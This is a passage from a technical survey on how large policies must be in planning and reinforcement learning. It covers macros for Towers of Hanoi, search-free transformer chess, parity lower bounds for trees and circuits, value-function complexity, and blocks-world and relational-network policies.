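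The random-walk policy is small and chooses each action quickly, but it may need exponentially many actions. Planning in reversible domains is still PSPACE-complete, and the random walk only replaces computation with extra actions. With ordinary discounting, it could receive almost no reward. The method also doesn't suit chess, because captures can't be undone.

In experiments, neither the random planner nor Graphplan, a leading planner of the time, was consistently faster. Graphplan did clearly better in the blocks world, where a block can go to many places and often only one is right. The random planner solved larger versions than Graphplan could of a puzzle whose shortest solutions are exponentially long, but where the agent never has more than two moves and one of them leads towards the goal. Jonsson and colleagues suggest that the share of good moves matters more than the length of the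 solution.

### Long plans with short descriptions

In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64 discs. A planner can represent the plan with macros, which are named lists of actions and other macros. To move 64 discs from peg A to peg C, the player moves 63 discs from A to B, the largest disc from A to C, and then the 63 discs from B to C. For 64 discs, 384 macros are enough, one for each number of discs and ordered pair of pegs, and each macro has at most three entries.

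The macros also let us look up any move without listing the earlier ones. Moving 63 discs takes 2⁶³ − 1 moves, so the largest disc moves at step 2⁶³. For any other step, we check whether it falls in the first or second transfer of 63 discs and repeat the calculation there. *Automaton Plans* (Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, 2014) extends macros with parameters and branches, so one routine can serve for many similar sequences.

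*Limits for Compact Representations of Plans* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2011) points out that a recursive description of this kind explains the solution better than a list of moves. An engineer could hardly analyse an exponentially long list, and may only need to understand how the plan works.

Not every long plan has such a description. Bäckström and Jonsson consider a counter with n binary digits that must count from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, where each step can also set an irrelevant switch to on or off. There are 2^(2ⁿ − 1) plans, and almost all of them have a K that is exponential in n. But the plan that always leaves the switch off is very simple. So a typical solution can be impossible to compress even when another solution has a short description, and an engineer who studies an arbitrary solution may find no pattern in it.

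In some planning problems, the next action is always obvious but later ones are hard to predict. For each n, one such problem has the agent go through every 3-SAT formula with n variables, try all settings of the variables, and perform one of two actions to report whether the formula is satisfiable. Only one action is possible at any moment, so a small program can produce the plan step by step. The position of each report is easy to calculate, so if we had a compact way to look up the action at any given position, we could decide 3-SAT in polynomial time, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

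Like the Collatz policy, this plan is easy to follow, but it is hard to predict what it will do much later. Since macros always permit fast lookup, the result also implies that some solvable problems have no small macro plan. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson's *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* shows that neither a compact universal plan nor a compact plan with fast lookup can always replace the other.

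Responding quickly to each request does not guarantee useful progress. Bäckström and Jonsson describe a program for reversible domains that keeps performing an action and undoing it while a slow planner works out the next useful step. The program always answers promptly and eventually reaches the goal, but most of its actions achieve nothing.

A planner can combine search with stored help for each domain, such as macros or rules about which subgoals to pursue first. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no polynomial amount of such help is enough to decide quickly, for all starting states and goals in every domain, whether a solution exists. Stored help can still save a lot of time in particular domains.

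### Perfect chess and strong chess

In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on n × n boards is EXPTIME-complete. Their version has no equivalent of the fifty-move rule, so games can last exponentially long. Since EXPTIME is provably larger than P, no single polynomial-time program can play perfectly on boards of all sizes. But nobody has ruled out perfect play by polynomial-size circuits, with a different circuit for each board size.

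The theorem also implies nothing about the ordinary 8 × 8 board, which has a finite number of positions. A large enough table would allow perfect play with one lookup per move, although nobody could build it. Chess on small boards can be solved exactly. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) deals with a 5 × 5 version. Experiments are needed to find how much program size or time strong but imperfect play on the full board requires.

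In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to replace search with a neural network. They had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, evaluate about 15 billion moves from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one machine. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. The policy uses the network to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without considering the opponent's replies.

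The network can't simply be recalling positions, since only 14.7 percent of the positions in its test games, mostly from openings, had appeared in training. Its online Elo rating was 2895 against humans in fast games, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may take more advantage of its occasional tactical mistakes, and that humans often resign lost games that programs would play on.

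The ratings below come from a tournament among the programs. A player rated 400 points above its opponent scores, on average, about ten times as many game points as that opponent.

| Player | Search | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's value network | none | 1992 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2470 |
| 9-million-parameter network | none | 2025 |
| 136-million-parameter network | none | 2259 |
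| 270-million-parameter network | none | 2299 |
| Leela Chess Zero's value network | none | 2418 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations per move | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 |

A value network estimates how good a position is, and a simulation follows one promising line of play. Adding 400 simulations per move raised the ratings of both AlphaZero and Leela by more than 400 points. By contrast, doubling the network from 136 million to 270 million parameters added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether larger networks could close the remaining gap to Stockfish.

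The network had the same trouble as the agent with the lamp. Stockfish's evaluations gave every forced mate a winning chance of 100 percent, however long it took, so the network could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. The researchers solved this by consulting Stockfish when the top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99 percent. The policy they tested therefore used some search to finish games it was already winning.

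A better network design can improve play without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) adapts the network's structure to chess. According to Ruoss and colleagues, its networks outperform theirs at a similar size while using less computation. One with about 240 million parameters recognises a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break down, and finds the only move that reaches it.

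By contrast, *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes attempts to write a network's weights directly, without training. The most successful attempt scored about 33 percent against its hardest search-based opponents at Connect Four and Othello, while the others scored zero against theirs. Its results worsened steadily as the opponents searched deeper. It also produced networks for two simple chess endgames that read out the stored distance to checkmate instead of relying on rules of thumb.

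### The exchange rate between training and search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training can reduce the search an agent needs. He used Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because the board's size is easy to vary. On a 9 × 9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. At that rate, an agent that examines one position per move could match one that examines 225 if it were trained with about a hundred times as much computation.

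Jones was surprised that training was such an efficient substitute for search, because search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the agent for all the positions that may arise. But training happens once, and the agent can use the result in any number of games. If it has to make only a few decisions, search is likely to take less compute overall.

Training for perfect play took about seven times as much compute each time the board grew by one row and column. From 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, the compute required grew by a factor of more than 100,000. Jones measured training compute, not the size of the smallest network that could play perfectly, so this growth doesn't prove that good policies must become large.

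Search can also make short policies competitive with trained networks. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compares short heuristics with trained networks on a 13 × 13 Hex board. Networks with search won between 81.1 and 99.6 percent of games against the same networks without it. The heuristics beat the networks in every game, both when neither side searched and when both did. But search with general-purpose methods could not match a deep network specialised for Hex. Because the networks they beat were poor, the heuristics' wins do not show that short heuristics are enough for the strongest play.

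### Whether people can understand a search

A perfect chess program a few pages long would always pick a move with the best result it can force, so we know without running it that it would never throw away a won position. But reading the program wouldn't tell us most of its moves. Nobody knows what its first move would be, or whether it could force a win as White.

Practical programs stop searching after a while and estimate who is ahead. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, teaches this with a small Python program called Sunfish, which bases its estimates on tables that give each piece a value on each square. Students measure how much each search technique adds to the program's rating. They can read the values in the tables, but to predict the program's move in a difficult position they would still have to repeat the search. The strongest programs use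 neural networks for their estimates, so even the estimates are hard to interpret.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, argued that people can understand a policy only if it demands neither too much memory nor too much calculation. He called the range between these limits the human window. For the endgame of king and pawn against king, a lookup table needs 196,608 entries, even after allowing for the board's left-right symmetry, and nobody could memorise them. A full search can involve far too many lines of play for a person to follow. Chess players instead use concepts such as the "rule of the square", which lets them judge, without counting out the moves, whether a lone king can catch a running pawn.

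Michie and his students looked for machine strategies in chess endgames, where tables could supply the correct answers. Niblett's thesis, *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames* (1982), covered how to validate such strategies. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues recount in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) that researchers also trained decision trees to predict how many moves a win would take. Although experts had carefully chosen the features, the trees were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them. A later system limited each definition to between five and nine rules, in line with estimates of human short-term memory capacity.

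Ai and colleagues turn the human window into two measurable limits, which they call a cognitive window. The first concerns learning. If a program has n rules, each following one of m patterns with up to j conditions, and uses p different predicates, a learner has to pick it out from about

mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

possible programs. With four patterns, two conditions per rule and five predicates, each additional rule multiplies this number by 500. They conjecture that an explanation does harm when the number exceeds what its readers can handle.

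The second limit is on the work of executing the program, which Ai and colleagues measure by adding up the symbols a person has to process while applying it. In noughts and crosses, a board counts as 10 units, and finding one legal move takes 34. They conjecture that an explanation can't help unless applying it takes less processing than solving the problem with only the basic rules of the game.

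A comparison of two programs for noughts and crosses shows that a shorter program can need more computation. The shorter one can only make moves and recognise a win. To win in two moves, it looks for a move after which the opponent can neither win at once nor prevent a win on the next turn, so it has to try out the replies. The longer one can also count pairs, meaning two marks of one player in a line whose third square is empty. It looks for a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. It has eight rules instead of six, but needs less computation when a win takes two or three moves.

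Ai and colleagues tested the limits on people by disguising noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources, so that participants couldn't rely on strategies they already knew. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, studied nine examples with or without explanations, and then chose moves in another 15 positions. Compared with examples alone, explanations within both limits led to significantly better play, while explanations outside the limits led to significantly worse play.

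## Decision trees, shallow circuits and the choice of vocabulary

The longer of the two programs for noughts and crosses took less work to apply because it could count pairs, which the shorter one couldn't do. The longer program's vocabulary suited the game better, and a badly chosen vocabulary can make a policy enormous. For some restricted forms of policy, we can prove this without assuming anything about P, NP or PSPACE.

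### Parity in a decision tree

Suppose the state is n fair random bits, and the agent chooses 0 or 1, which ends the episode. The agent earns 1 if its choice equals the parity of the bits, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. The policy is a decision tree that tests one bit at each node.

If the path to a leaf skips even one bit, the skipped bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it determines whether the total is odd or even. The action at that leaf is therefore right exactly half the time. A leaf can always be right only if its path tests all n bits, and then it covers just one of the 2ⁿ states. So a tree with L leaves is right with probability at most

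1/2 + L/2ⁿ⁺¹.

For 20 bits, a perfect tree needs 1,048,576 leaves, and 90 percent accuracy takes at least about 839,000. This bound is almost exact, because a tree can test every bit in four fifths of the states and stop early in the rest, which adds at most 20 leaves. A single leaf earns 0.5 and 100,000 leaves earn at most 0.548, whereas a single leaf earned nearly the maximum for the AND of ten bits.

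By other measures the policy is small. A circuit of 19 gates can compute the parity of 20 bits if each gate outputs whether its two inputs differ. A diagram of one-bit tests needs only 39 nodes if its branches can rejoin, because it only has to track whether the number of ones so far is odd. A tree can't merge branches, so it has to repeat the same tests on different branches.

Changing the tests also shrinks the tree:

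| What a node may test | Leaves for perfect play, 20 bits | Leaves for 90 percent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| one bit | 1,048,576 | about 839,000 |
| whether at least k bits are 1, for any k | 21 | 7 |
| whether the number of ones is odd | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, a perfect tree has one leaf for each possible number of ones. That number is usually close to ten, so a tree can group the extreme values together and reach 90 percent with seven leaves.

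The bound for one-bit tests also depends on the bits being fair. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.9, a tree can test the bits in order, stopping at the fourth zero and returning a guess. This tree has 6,196 leaves and is right at least 93 percent of the time.

### Circuits with few layers

These numbers might be due only to the clumsiness of trees. Constant-depth circuits are more flexible. They are built from NOT gates and from AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs, and their number of layers stays fixed as n grows. A two-layer circuit can compute a policy such as "choose 1 if A and B hold, or if C and D hold".

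*Separating Circuits* (2021) explains that, for parity, every rule in such a list must mention all n bits. A rule that left one out would apply to both odd and even states. With 20 bits, the list therefore needs 524,288 rules. But with a third layer, 97 gates are enough, not counting negations. We split the bits into five groups of four, describe the parity of each group separately, and list the 16 combinations of group parities that make the total odd.

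In 1984, Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved that circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity with polynomially many gates. Johan Håstad later showed that a circuit with d layers needs at least 2 to the power n^(1/(d−1))/10 gates for n input bits. With three layers, this bound exceeds a million gates only from about 40,000 bits, so it doesn't conflict with the 97 gates for 20 bits. The theorem relies on no unproven assumptions, but it gives no useful bound for inputs as short as those of many small controllers.

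Allowing mistakes doesn't help much when inputs are long. *A Satisfiability Algorithm for AC0* (2011) shows that small constant-depth circuits agree with parity on barely more than half of such inputs, so a policy of this form would earn little more than 0.5 in the parity task.

Adding a new type of gate to a shallow circuit makes parity easier to compute only if the gate suits the task. A single gate that tests whether the number of ones is even would be enough, but with gates that test whether it is divisible by 3, the circuit still needs exponential size. The exponential bound follows from work by Razborov and Smolensky, which *A Duality Between Depth-Three Formulas and Approximation by Depth-Two* (2017) builds on. Gates that test whether at least k bits are 1 also help. They can compute the parity of 20 bits with 21 gates in two layers, and neural networks can easily imitate them.

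### Simple policies with complicated value functions

*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) uses parity to compare the complexity of an environment with that of its value function. In its parity MDP, the state is n bits, and each action flips the bits at two chosen positions, or changes nothing if the positions are the same. The agent earns a reward of 1 at every step when all bits are 0, and the episode lasts n steps.

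Small constant-depth circuits can compute the next state and the reward, but not the optimal value. Every action changes the number of ones by two or leaves it the same, so the agent can reach the all-zero state only if that number is even at the start. The optimal value is therefore positive when the number of ones is even and zero when it is odd. If a small constant-depth circuit could compute this value, we could use it to compute parity, which no such circuit can do.

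The optimal policy is much simpler than the value function. It flips the first two ones, and if there are fewer than two, it names the first position twice. No action can remove more than two ones, so no policy reaches the all-zero state sooner. From an odd state the agent can't earn anything, so every action is equally good.

This policy has a small constant-depth circuit. For each pair of positions, one AND gate checks that both bits are 1 and that every other bit before the second position is 0. With 20 bits, that takes 190 of these gates. A decision tree that tests the bits in order and stops at the second 1 needs 211 leaves, while a tree that determines whether the value is positive needs all 1,048,576 possible leaves. So a complicated value function doesn't imply a complicated policy, even when both use the same vocabulary.

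The main theorem of Zhu and colleagues covers a broader class, the majority MDPs, in which the state contains n bits and a pointer to one of them. The agent can flip the bit at the pointer or advance the pointer. Once the pointer reaches its last position, the agent earns 1 for every step when the bits match a target pattern. From the starting position, the optimal value is n + 1 minus the number of wrong bits. The first binary digit of the number of wrong bits shows whether most of the bits are wrong, and small constant-depth circuits can't compute that.

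The policy is again simple. It flips the bit at the pointer if that bit is wrong, and otherwise moves on. Zhu and colleagues write out this policy in their proof as a step towards calculating the value. They also prove a version in which flips work only when a randomly chosen condition holds, so the result doesn't depend on a single carefully designed environment.

The lower bound disappears if the circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Feng and Zhong point out that neural networks with a constant number of layers and polynomial size can therefore represent everything in the majority MDPs, including the value function. In their own environments, such networks can't represent some value functions, assuming that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can't solve every problem in P, which nobody has proved. *Bringing Value Models Back*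 (2026) applies this conditional result to language models, arguing that estimating a value may take more sequential reasoning than a predictor can do in one pass.

To see whether value functions are also harder to represent in practice, Zhu and colleagues trained agents in five environments of the physics simulator MuJoCo, from a balancing pendulum to a four-legged robot. They fitted small neural networks to the transitions, the rewards and the agents' value functions, which estimate future reward. The errors were consistently much larger for the value functions. Feng and Zhong repeated the comparison in four environments and added the policy. The policy's error was always smaller than the value function's but larger than those of the transitions and rewards.

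These measurements are only loosely related to the theorems. A simulated robot's next state is close to its current one, so a network can predict it fairly well by copying its input. The policies came from training and may not be optimal, and a poor copy of a policy may still earn a good return.

### A policy that depends on one digit

In some environments with simple dynamics, the policy looks complicated. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs one whose state is a single number s between 0 and 1. Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole-number part. Action 1 does the same but also adds 2⁻ᴴ, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever s is at least one half, and a small penalty whenever it takes action 1.

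In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the reward is the first digit. Let γ be 0.75, so that H is 4, and let s be 0.01100. Action 0 leads to 0.1100 and action 1 to 0.1101. The extra 1 reaches the first place three steps later and adds a reward of about 0.32 after discounting. This is more than the fee of about 0.21, so action 1 is worthwhile. If the fifth digit of s had been 1, action 0 would have moved that 1 into the fourth place without the fee.

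In general, the optimal policy chooses action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 is 0. This digit alternates between 0 and 1 as s increases from 0 to 1, so the policy has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces (intervals on which the action stays the same). There are 32 pieces for H = 4 and about two million for H = 20. By contrast, the graph of the next state against s has at most three straight pieces for each action.

Dong and colleagues also prove that any policy earning at least 92 percent of the best return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. The reason is much the same as for the parity tree. A policy with few pieces takes the same action throughout most of the tiny intervals in which digit H + 1 takes both values, so it is wrong in half of each such interval. Few pieces also leave the agent's states spread almost evenly, so it can't avoid the places where mistakes lose a lot of reward.

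A network with a fixed number of layers can produce exponentially many pieces only if its layers are exponentially wide, so no such network of polynomial width reaches 92 percent either. But the policy "always choose action 0" has one piece and earns about 73 percent of the best return when H is large. The theorem doesn't settle how much of the gap between 73 and 92 percent a small policy could close. The proof also assumes that H is above 500, so the optimal action depends on a digit beyond the 500th, which requires far more precision than any physical sensor can provide.

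A tree that can test individual binary digits needs only two leaves, for any H. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) proposes measuring a policy by the number of boundaries between regions with different actions instead of by the number of states. This works well for threshold rules, such as reordering when stock falls below a certain level. But the number of boundaries depends on how we arrange the states, and the one-digit rule has millions of boundaries if we arrange them along a line.

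To see whether this happens without careful design, Dong and colleagues generated random environments with a horizon of ten steps and simple piecewise-linear dynamics. In 8.6 percent of 1,000 fully random environments, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. When they made the dynamics fluctuate more, the optimal policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7 percent of environments. These counts are for exactly optimal policies, so simpler policies may have earned almost as much reward.

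In one environment whose optimal policy had 765 pieces, a standard learning algorithm failed to reach a near-optimal return even when its network had 16,384 hidden units. Adding a three-step lookahead search fixed this. Dong and colleagues concluded that the network couldn't represent a good enough policy.

A later experiment suggests that training may be a large part of the problem. In *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) adapted the random environments and tried to fit the value function directly. Networks with four and twelve layers both fitted it badly after 400 passes through the data, but the four-layer network fitted it well after 2,000. When they first converted the state into sine waves of many frequencies, a network succeeded within 400 passes. Sine waves suit a function that rises and falls rapidly, so this change of vocabulary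 made the function easier to learn, even though the original network could already represent it.

Dong and colleagues also looked for the problem in more realistic tasks, including a simulated hand that turns a cube. In every task they tested, a sufficiently large network could represent the best known policy.

### When a new feature makes a policy clearer

In each of these examples, the lower bound measures how badly the vocabulary fits the task. The same policy is huge in one vocabulary and tiny in another, so the claim that "every good tree is large" means little until we know what the nodes are allowed to test.

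Engineers face this choice with real controllers. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, describe a cruise control that must never hit the car in front but should stay close to it. A program had produced a safe controller as a table, which they rewrote in several forms:

| Form of the controller | Size |
|---|---|
| table | 300,000 lines |
| binary decision diagram, which tests single bits | 1,448 nodes |
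| tree with standard tests | 987 nodes |
| tree with tests based on the equations of motion | 11 nodes |
| tree that only slows down, to the minimum speed | 3 nodes |

The 3-node tree is safe but drives badly. The 11-node tree keeps all the safe choices of the original and performs as well as possible. It was also clear enough to reveal a bug in the model of the cars. We could hardly have inferred from the 987-node tree that such a short description existed. (Trees trained from data, and the returns they achieve, are a separate matter.)

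No vocabulary chosen in advance can make decision trees small for every task. Suppose a designer fixes a million yes-or-no features of a 20-bit state. Describing a tree then takes about 23 bits per leaf, 20 to name a feature and 3 for the tree's shape and the action. Specifying an arbitrary policy with two actions takes 1,048,576 bits, one for each state, so almost all policies still need trees with about 46,000 leaves or more. A feature that makes a policy's tree much smaller has to reflect some regularity in the task.

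Features can also hide a policy's complexity. With the feature "the best action is 1", any policy with two actions becomes a tree with two leaves, just as Ginsberg's ideal sensor would have left the robot nothing to compute. We can detect this by counting the definitions of the features as part of the policy. The parity feature adds 19 gates and removes more than a million leaves, so the policy is smaller even with the definition counted. For a random answer key with a million entries, the feature would have to contain the entire key, so the policy would be no smaller.

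A feature can pass this test and still be hard to understand. If a trained neural network computes the feature, the whole policy may be smaller than the original table, but a reader of the two-leaf tree learns only that the agent does whatever the network indicates. Ashok and colleagues warn that even simple arithmetic can have this effect. If a program numbers the colours red, blue and green, it may find a useful test that adds half the colour's number to another variable, even though the sum has no intelligible meaning.

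Stopping distance is a better kind of feature because engineers understand it independently of the controller. They can calculate it, compare it with measurements on a test track and use it in other controllers. If a feature has no meaning apart from the policy, it doesn't make the policy less opaque, because the reader still has to analyse the feature to understand the policy.

The best vocabulary also depends on what we want to know, so some designers choose a policy language for the questions it makes easy to answer. In the parity MDP, we can predict the agent's next action in any state from the rule "flip the first two ones". But to predict whether the agent will ever get a reward, we need to know whether the number of ones is even, which the policy never uses.

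## Policies for worlds made of objects

The instruction "put every misplaced block on the table" is the same for nine blocks as for nine thousand, but a decision tree or circuit that reads one bit per fact needs more inputs for every extra block. If the vocabulary can refer to objects and their relations, we can look for a single policy of fixed size that works for any number of objects.

### Domains, instances and general policies

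A planning domain uses predicates and action schemas to describe a type of world. A predicate is a property or relation with variables for objects, such as clear(x), which means that nothing rests on x, or on(x, y), which means that x rests on y. An action schema is a template that lists what an action requires and what it changes. In a blocks world with a robot hand, unstack(x, y) requires that x is on y, x is clear and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds x, and y is clear. An instance adds the objects, a starting state and a goal. If actions have random effects and the agent earns rewards, the model is a relational MDP, but most of the results below concern actions with deterministic effects.

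Filling the open places with objects turns an instance into a factored environment with one true-or-false variable per possible fact. With fifty blocks, "on" alone takes 2,450 variables, while the domain description stays the same. A general policy solves every instance in a domain, or in a stated class of instances, and usually takes the goal as part of its input. Chapman's Blockhead was an early example.

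*Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) gives a general policy for clearing a block A, however many blocks there are. The policy's two features are whether the hand holds a block and how many blocks are above A.

- If the hand is empty and n is above 0, pick up a block so that n falls.
- If the hand holds a block, put it down so that n stays the same.

Each pick-up lowers n and nothing raises it, so the agent always finishes. If the second rule allowed n to change, the agent could put the same block back and pick it up again forever. The two rules are short partly because they leave the counting of blocks to the feature n. Computing n means following the whole stack above A, which takes longer for taller stacks.

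A general policy can be small partly because many states differ only in the names of the objects. In the Gripper domain, a robot with two grippers carries n balls from room A to room B. Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues point out in *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* that the only things that matter are how many balls are still in room A, how many the robot holds, and where the robot is. This leaves 6n different situations. With 50 balls, more than 2 × 10¹⁵ states reduce to 300 situations.

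Policies for the blocks world are short because the same test, such as whether a block is where it belongs, works for every block. Symmetry can't explain their shortness, because the goal gives each block its own place and so few blocks are interchangeable. In a set of 600 small instances, Drexler and colleagues found about 146,000 reachable states, and merging the symmetric ones still left 133,000.

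### Short plans and shortest plans

In *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, Gupta and Nau (1992) study a version without a hand. Each action moves one clear block onto another clear block or onto the table, which has room for all the blocks. They prove that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. The short rule mentioned earlier puts every misplaced block on the table and then builds the goal stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most twice as many moves as necessary.

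To prove the factor of two, we call a block well placed if it and everything beneath it are already where the goal requires, and misplaced otherwise. Suppose the goal specifies every block's position and k blocks are misplaced.

Every plan needs at least k moves. In any stack that contains misplaced blocks, the lowest one rests on the wrong thing, so it has to move. The agent can't move it before moving everything above it, and everything above it is misplaced too. So every misplaced block has to move at least once.

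The rule needs at most 2k moves. Clearing the misplaced blocks onto the table takes at most one move each and never disturbs a well-placed block, because no well-placed block rests on a misplaced one. The agent then repeatedly picks a misplaced block whose intended support is well placed and moves the block onto that support. The support is clear, because the only block that could be well placed on it is the one being moved. Such a block exists until the goal is complete, since the lowest unfinished place in any goal stack has a well-placed support. This phase also takes at most one move per misplaced block.

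The rule doesn't need memory either, because the agent is clearing whenever a misplaced block rests on another block, and building otherwise. If the goal leaves some positions open, Gupta and Nau show how to fill them in quickly without lengthening the shortest plan.

The factor of two is exact for this rule. If a hundred blocks each sit on the wrong block and belong on other blocks that are clear and well placed, the rule takes 200 moves when 100 would be enough. Gupta and Nau's own algorithm avoids this waste by moving a block straight to its final place whenever it can, and puts a block on the table temporarily only when it can't.

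That happens because of what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose a is on c and b is on d, but the goal is to have a on d and b on c. Neither a nor b can go to its final place until the other has moved, so the agent needs three moves for two misplaced blocks. When many deadlocks overlap, the hard part is choosing the smallest set of blocks to put on the table. Gupta and Nau show that this is as hard as removing the fewest arrows from a diagram so that no loops remain, which is an NP-complete problem. Breaking as many deadlocks as possible with each move doesn't always give the shortest plan. In one of their examples with 13 blocks, a single move breaks three of the six deadlocks, but every plan that includes it takes at least 16 moves, and the shortest plan takes 15.

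A policy that always follows a shortest plan would probably have to be very large. According to Jonsson and colleagues, Selman's *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity* (1994) proved that universal plans of polynomial size can't always produce shortest plans unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. For the blocks world, this follows from Gupta and Nau's result that deciding whether a plan of a given length exists is NP-complete. Suppose that for each n, a polynomial-size circuit could take any current and goal arrangement of n blocks and output the next move of a shortest plan. We could then decide whether a plan of a given length exists by following the circuit's moves to the goal, which takes at most 2n moves, and counting them. NP would therefore be in P/poly, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

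So allowing twice the minimum number of moves reduces the policy from more than polynomial size, under that assumption, to a fixed one-sentence rule. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiebaux tested several near-optimal methods on large random problems. The methods handled ten thousand blocks in a second and, on average, used well under twice the minimum number of moves.

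But how much a factor of two matters depends on the reward. If the agent earns 1 on reaching the goal and the discount factor is 0.99, a plan of 100 moves is worth 0.37 and one of 200 moves is worth 0.13. In this example, the rule could earn as little as 37 percent of the best return.

Other domains may be harder. *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* notes that planning for planetary rovers or for satellites that take pictures can encode set covering, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible. A companion paper uses this to prove limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the shortest plans.

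### How large a network has to be

A neural network can also serve as a general policy if it accepts any number of objects. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) studies how large such a network has to be. A relational neural network stores a vector of numbers for each object, each pair of objects, and so on up to a maximum group size, called its breadth. Its depth is its number of layers. It uses the same weights for all objects, so the number of weights stays fixed while the computation grows with the number of objects. With 50 objects, a network of breadth 2 handles 2,500 pairs per layer, and one of breadth 4 handles 6.25 million groups of four.

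The analysis uses goal regression, which means working backwards from the goal. Suppose C is on B and B is on A, and the agent wants to clear A. It has to unstack B, which requires that B is clear and the hand is empty. To clear B, it has to unstack C. The hand then holds C, so the agent has to put C down, but not back on B. While it empties its hand, it has to preserve a condition it has already achieved, that B is clear.

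The width of a problem is the largest number of such conditions that the agent must protect at once. Clearing a block has width 1. The definition also requires that the agent can achieve the preconditions of each action in a fixed order, where any shortest plan for the earlier ones extends to a shortest plan for all of them. If a slightly stronger version of this holds with width k, backward search takes time roughly proportional to Nᵏ⁺¹, where N is the number of possible facts.

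Mao and colleagues show how to build a network that carries out this search. Its depth is proportional to the length of the plan, and its breadth is (k + 1) times the largest number of places in a predicate. For clearing a block, the breadth is 4. If a simple test on the state shows which action should achieve each goal, the network doesn't need to search and can follow a single chain of subgoals, with a breadth of only 2. To clear A, for example, the right action is always to unstack whatever is on A.

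Applied to common test domains, the analysis gives three classes:

| Domains | Width | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 0 | constant | constant |
| Logistics, Rover, Elevator | 0 | constant | grows with the number of objects |
| Blocks world | 1 | constant | grows with the number of objects |
| Sokoban | not defined | grows | grows |

In Logistics, trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, and in Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. A policy for Gripper needs only constant depth because the robot can move directly between any two rooms and never has to find a path.

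The table assumes that the goal is a single fact, such as "A is clear", so it doesn't conflict with the NP-hardness of the blocks world, where the goal is a whole arrangement. An agent with several goals usually can't achieve them one by one, in any order, and still follow a shortest plan. If the plan doesn't have to be a shortest one, the agent can achieve them one at a time in Logistics, Gripper, Rover and Elevator.

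The results for particular domains are upper bounds, meaning that a network of a certain size is enough. "Grows" describes the network that Mao and colleagues construct, not the smallest possible. They note that a predicate above(x, y) would let a network of constant depth find the top block over A in one step. Even without this predicate, a network of breadth 3 doesn't need one layer per block. It can combine "x is on y" and "y is on z" to find all pairs of blocks two levels apart, then combine those to reach four levels, and so on, so six rounds are enough for a stack of 50.

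The paper cites one lower bound: for every breadth B, networks of breadth B can compute some logical formula that networks of breadth B − 1 cannot, however deep they are. But it doesn't connect this bound to any of the six domains. For Sokoban, it argues only informally that no simple rule can determine the order in which to move boxes that block the way. A better reason for pessimism is that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so unless every problem in PSPACE has polynomial-size circuits, no network of polynomial size can even recognise which positions are solvable.

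Mao and colleagues tested the effect of depth by training networks on problems with about ten objects and then increasing the number of objects, n. In their Assembly3 task, the agent picks one object from each of three categories so that the first matches the second and the second matches the third. Their Logistics task has only trucks and cities.

| Task | Layers | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
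| Assembly3, success rate | 1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Assembly3, success rate | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics, success rate | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics, success rate | n/5 + 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clearing a block, average moves | 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Clearing a block, average moves | n/10 + 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

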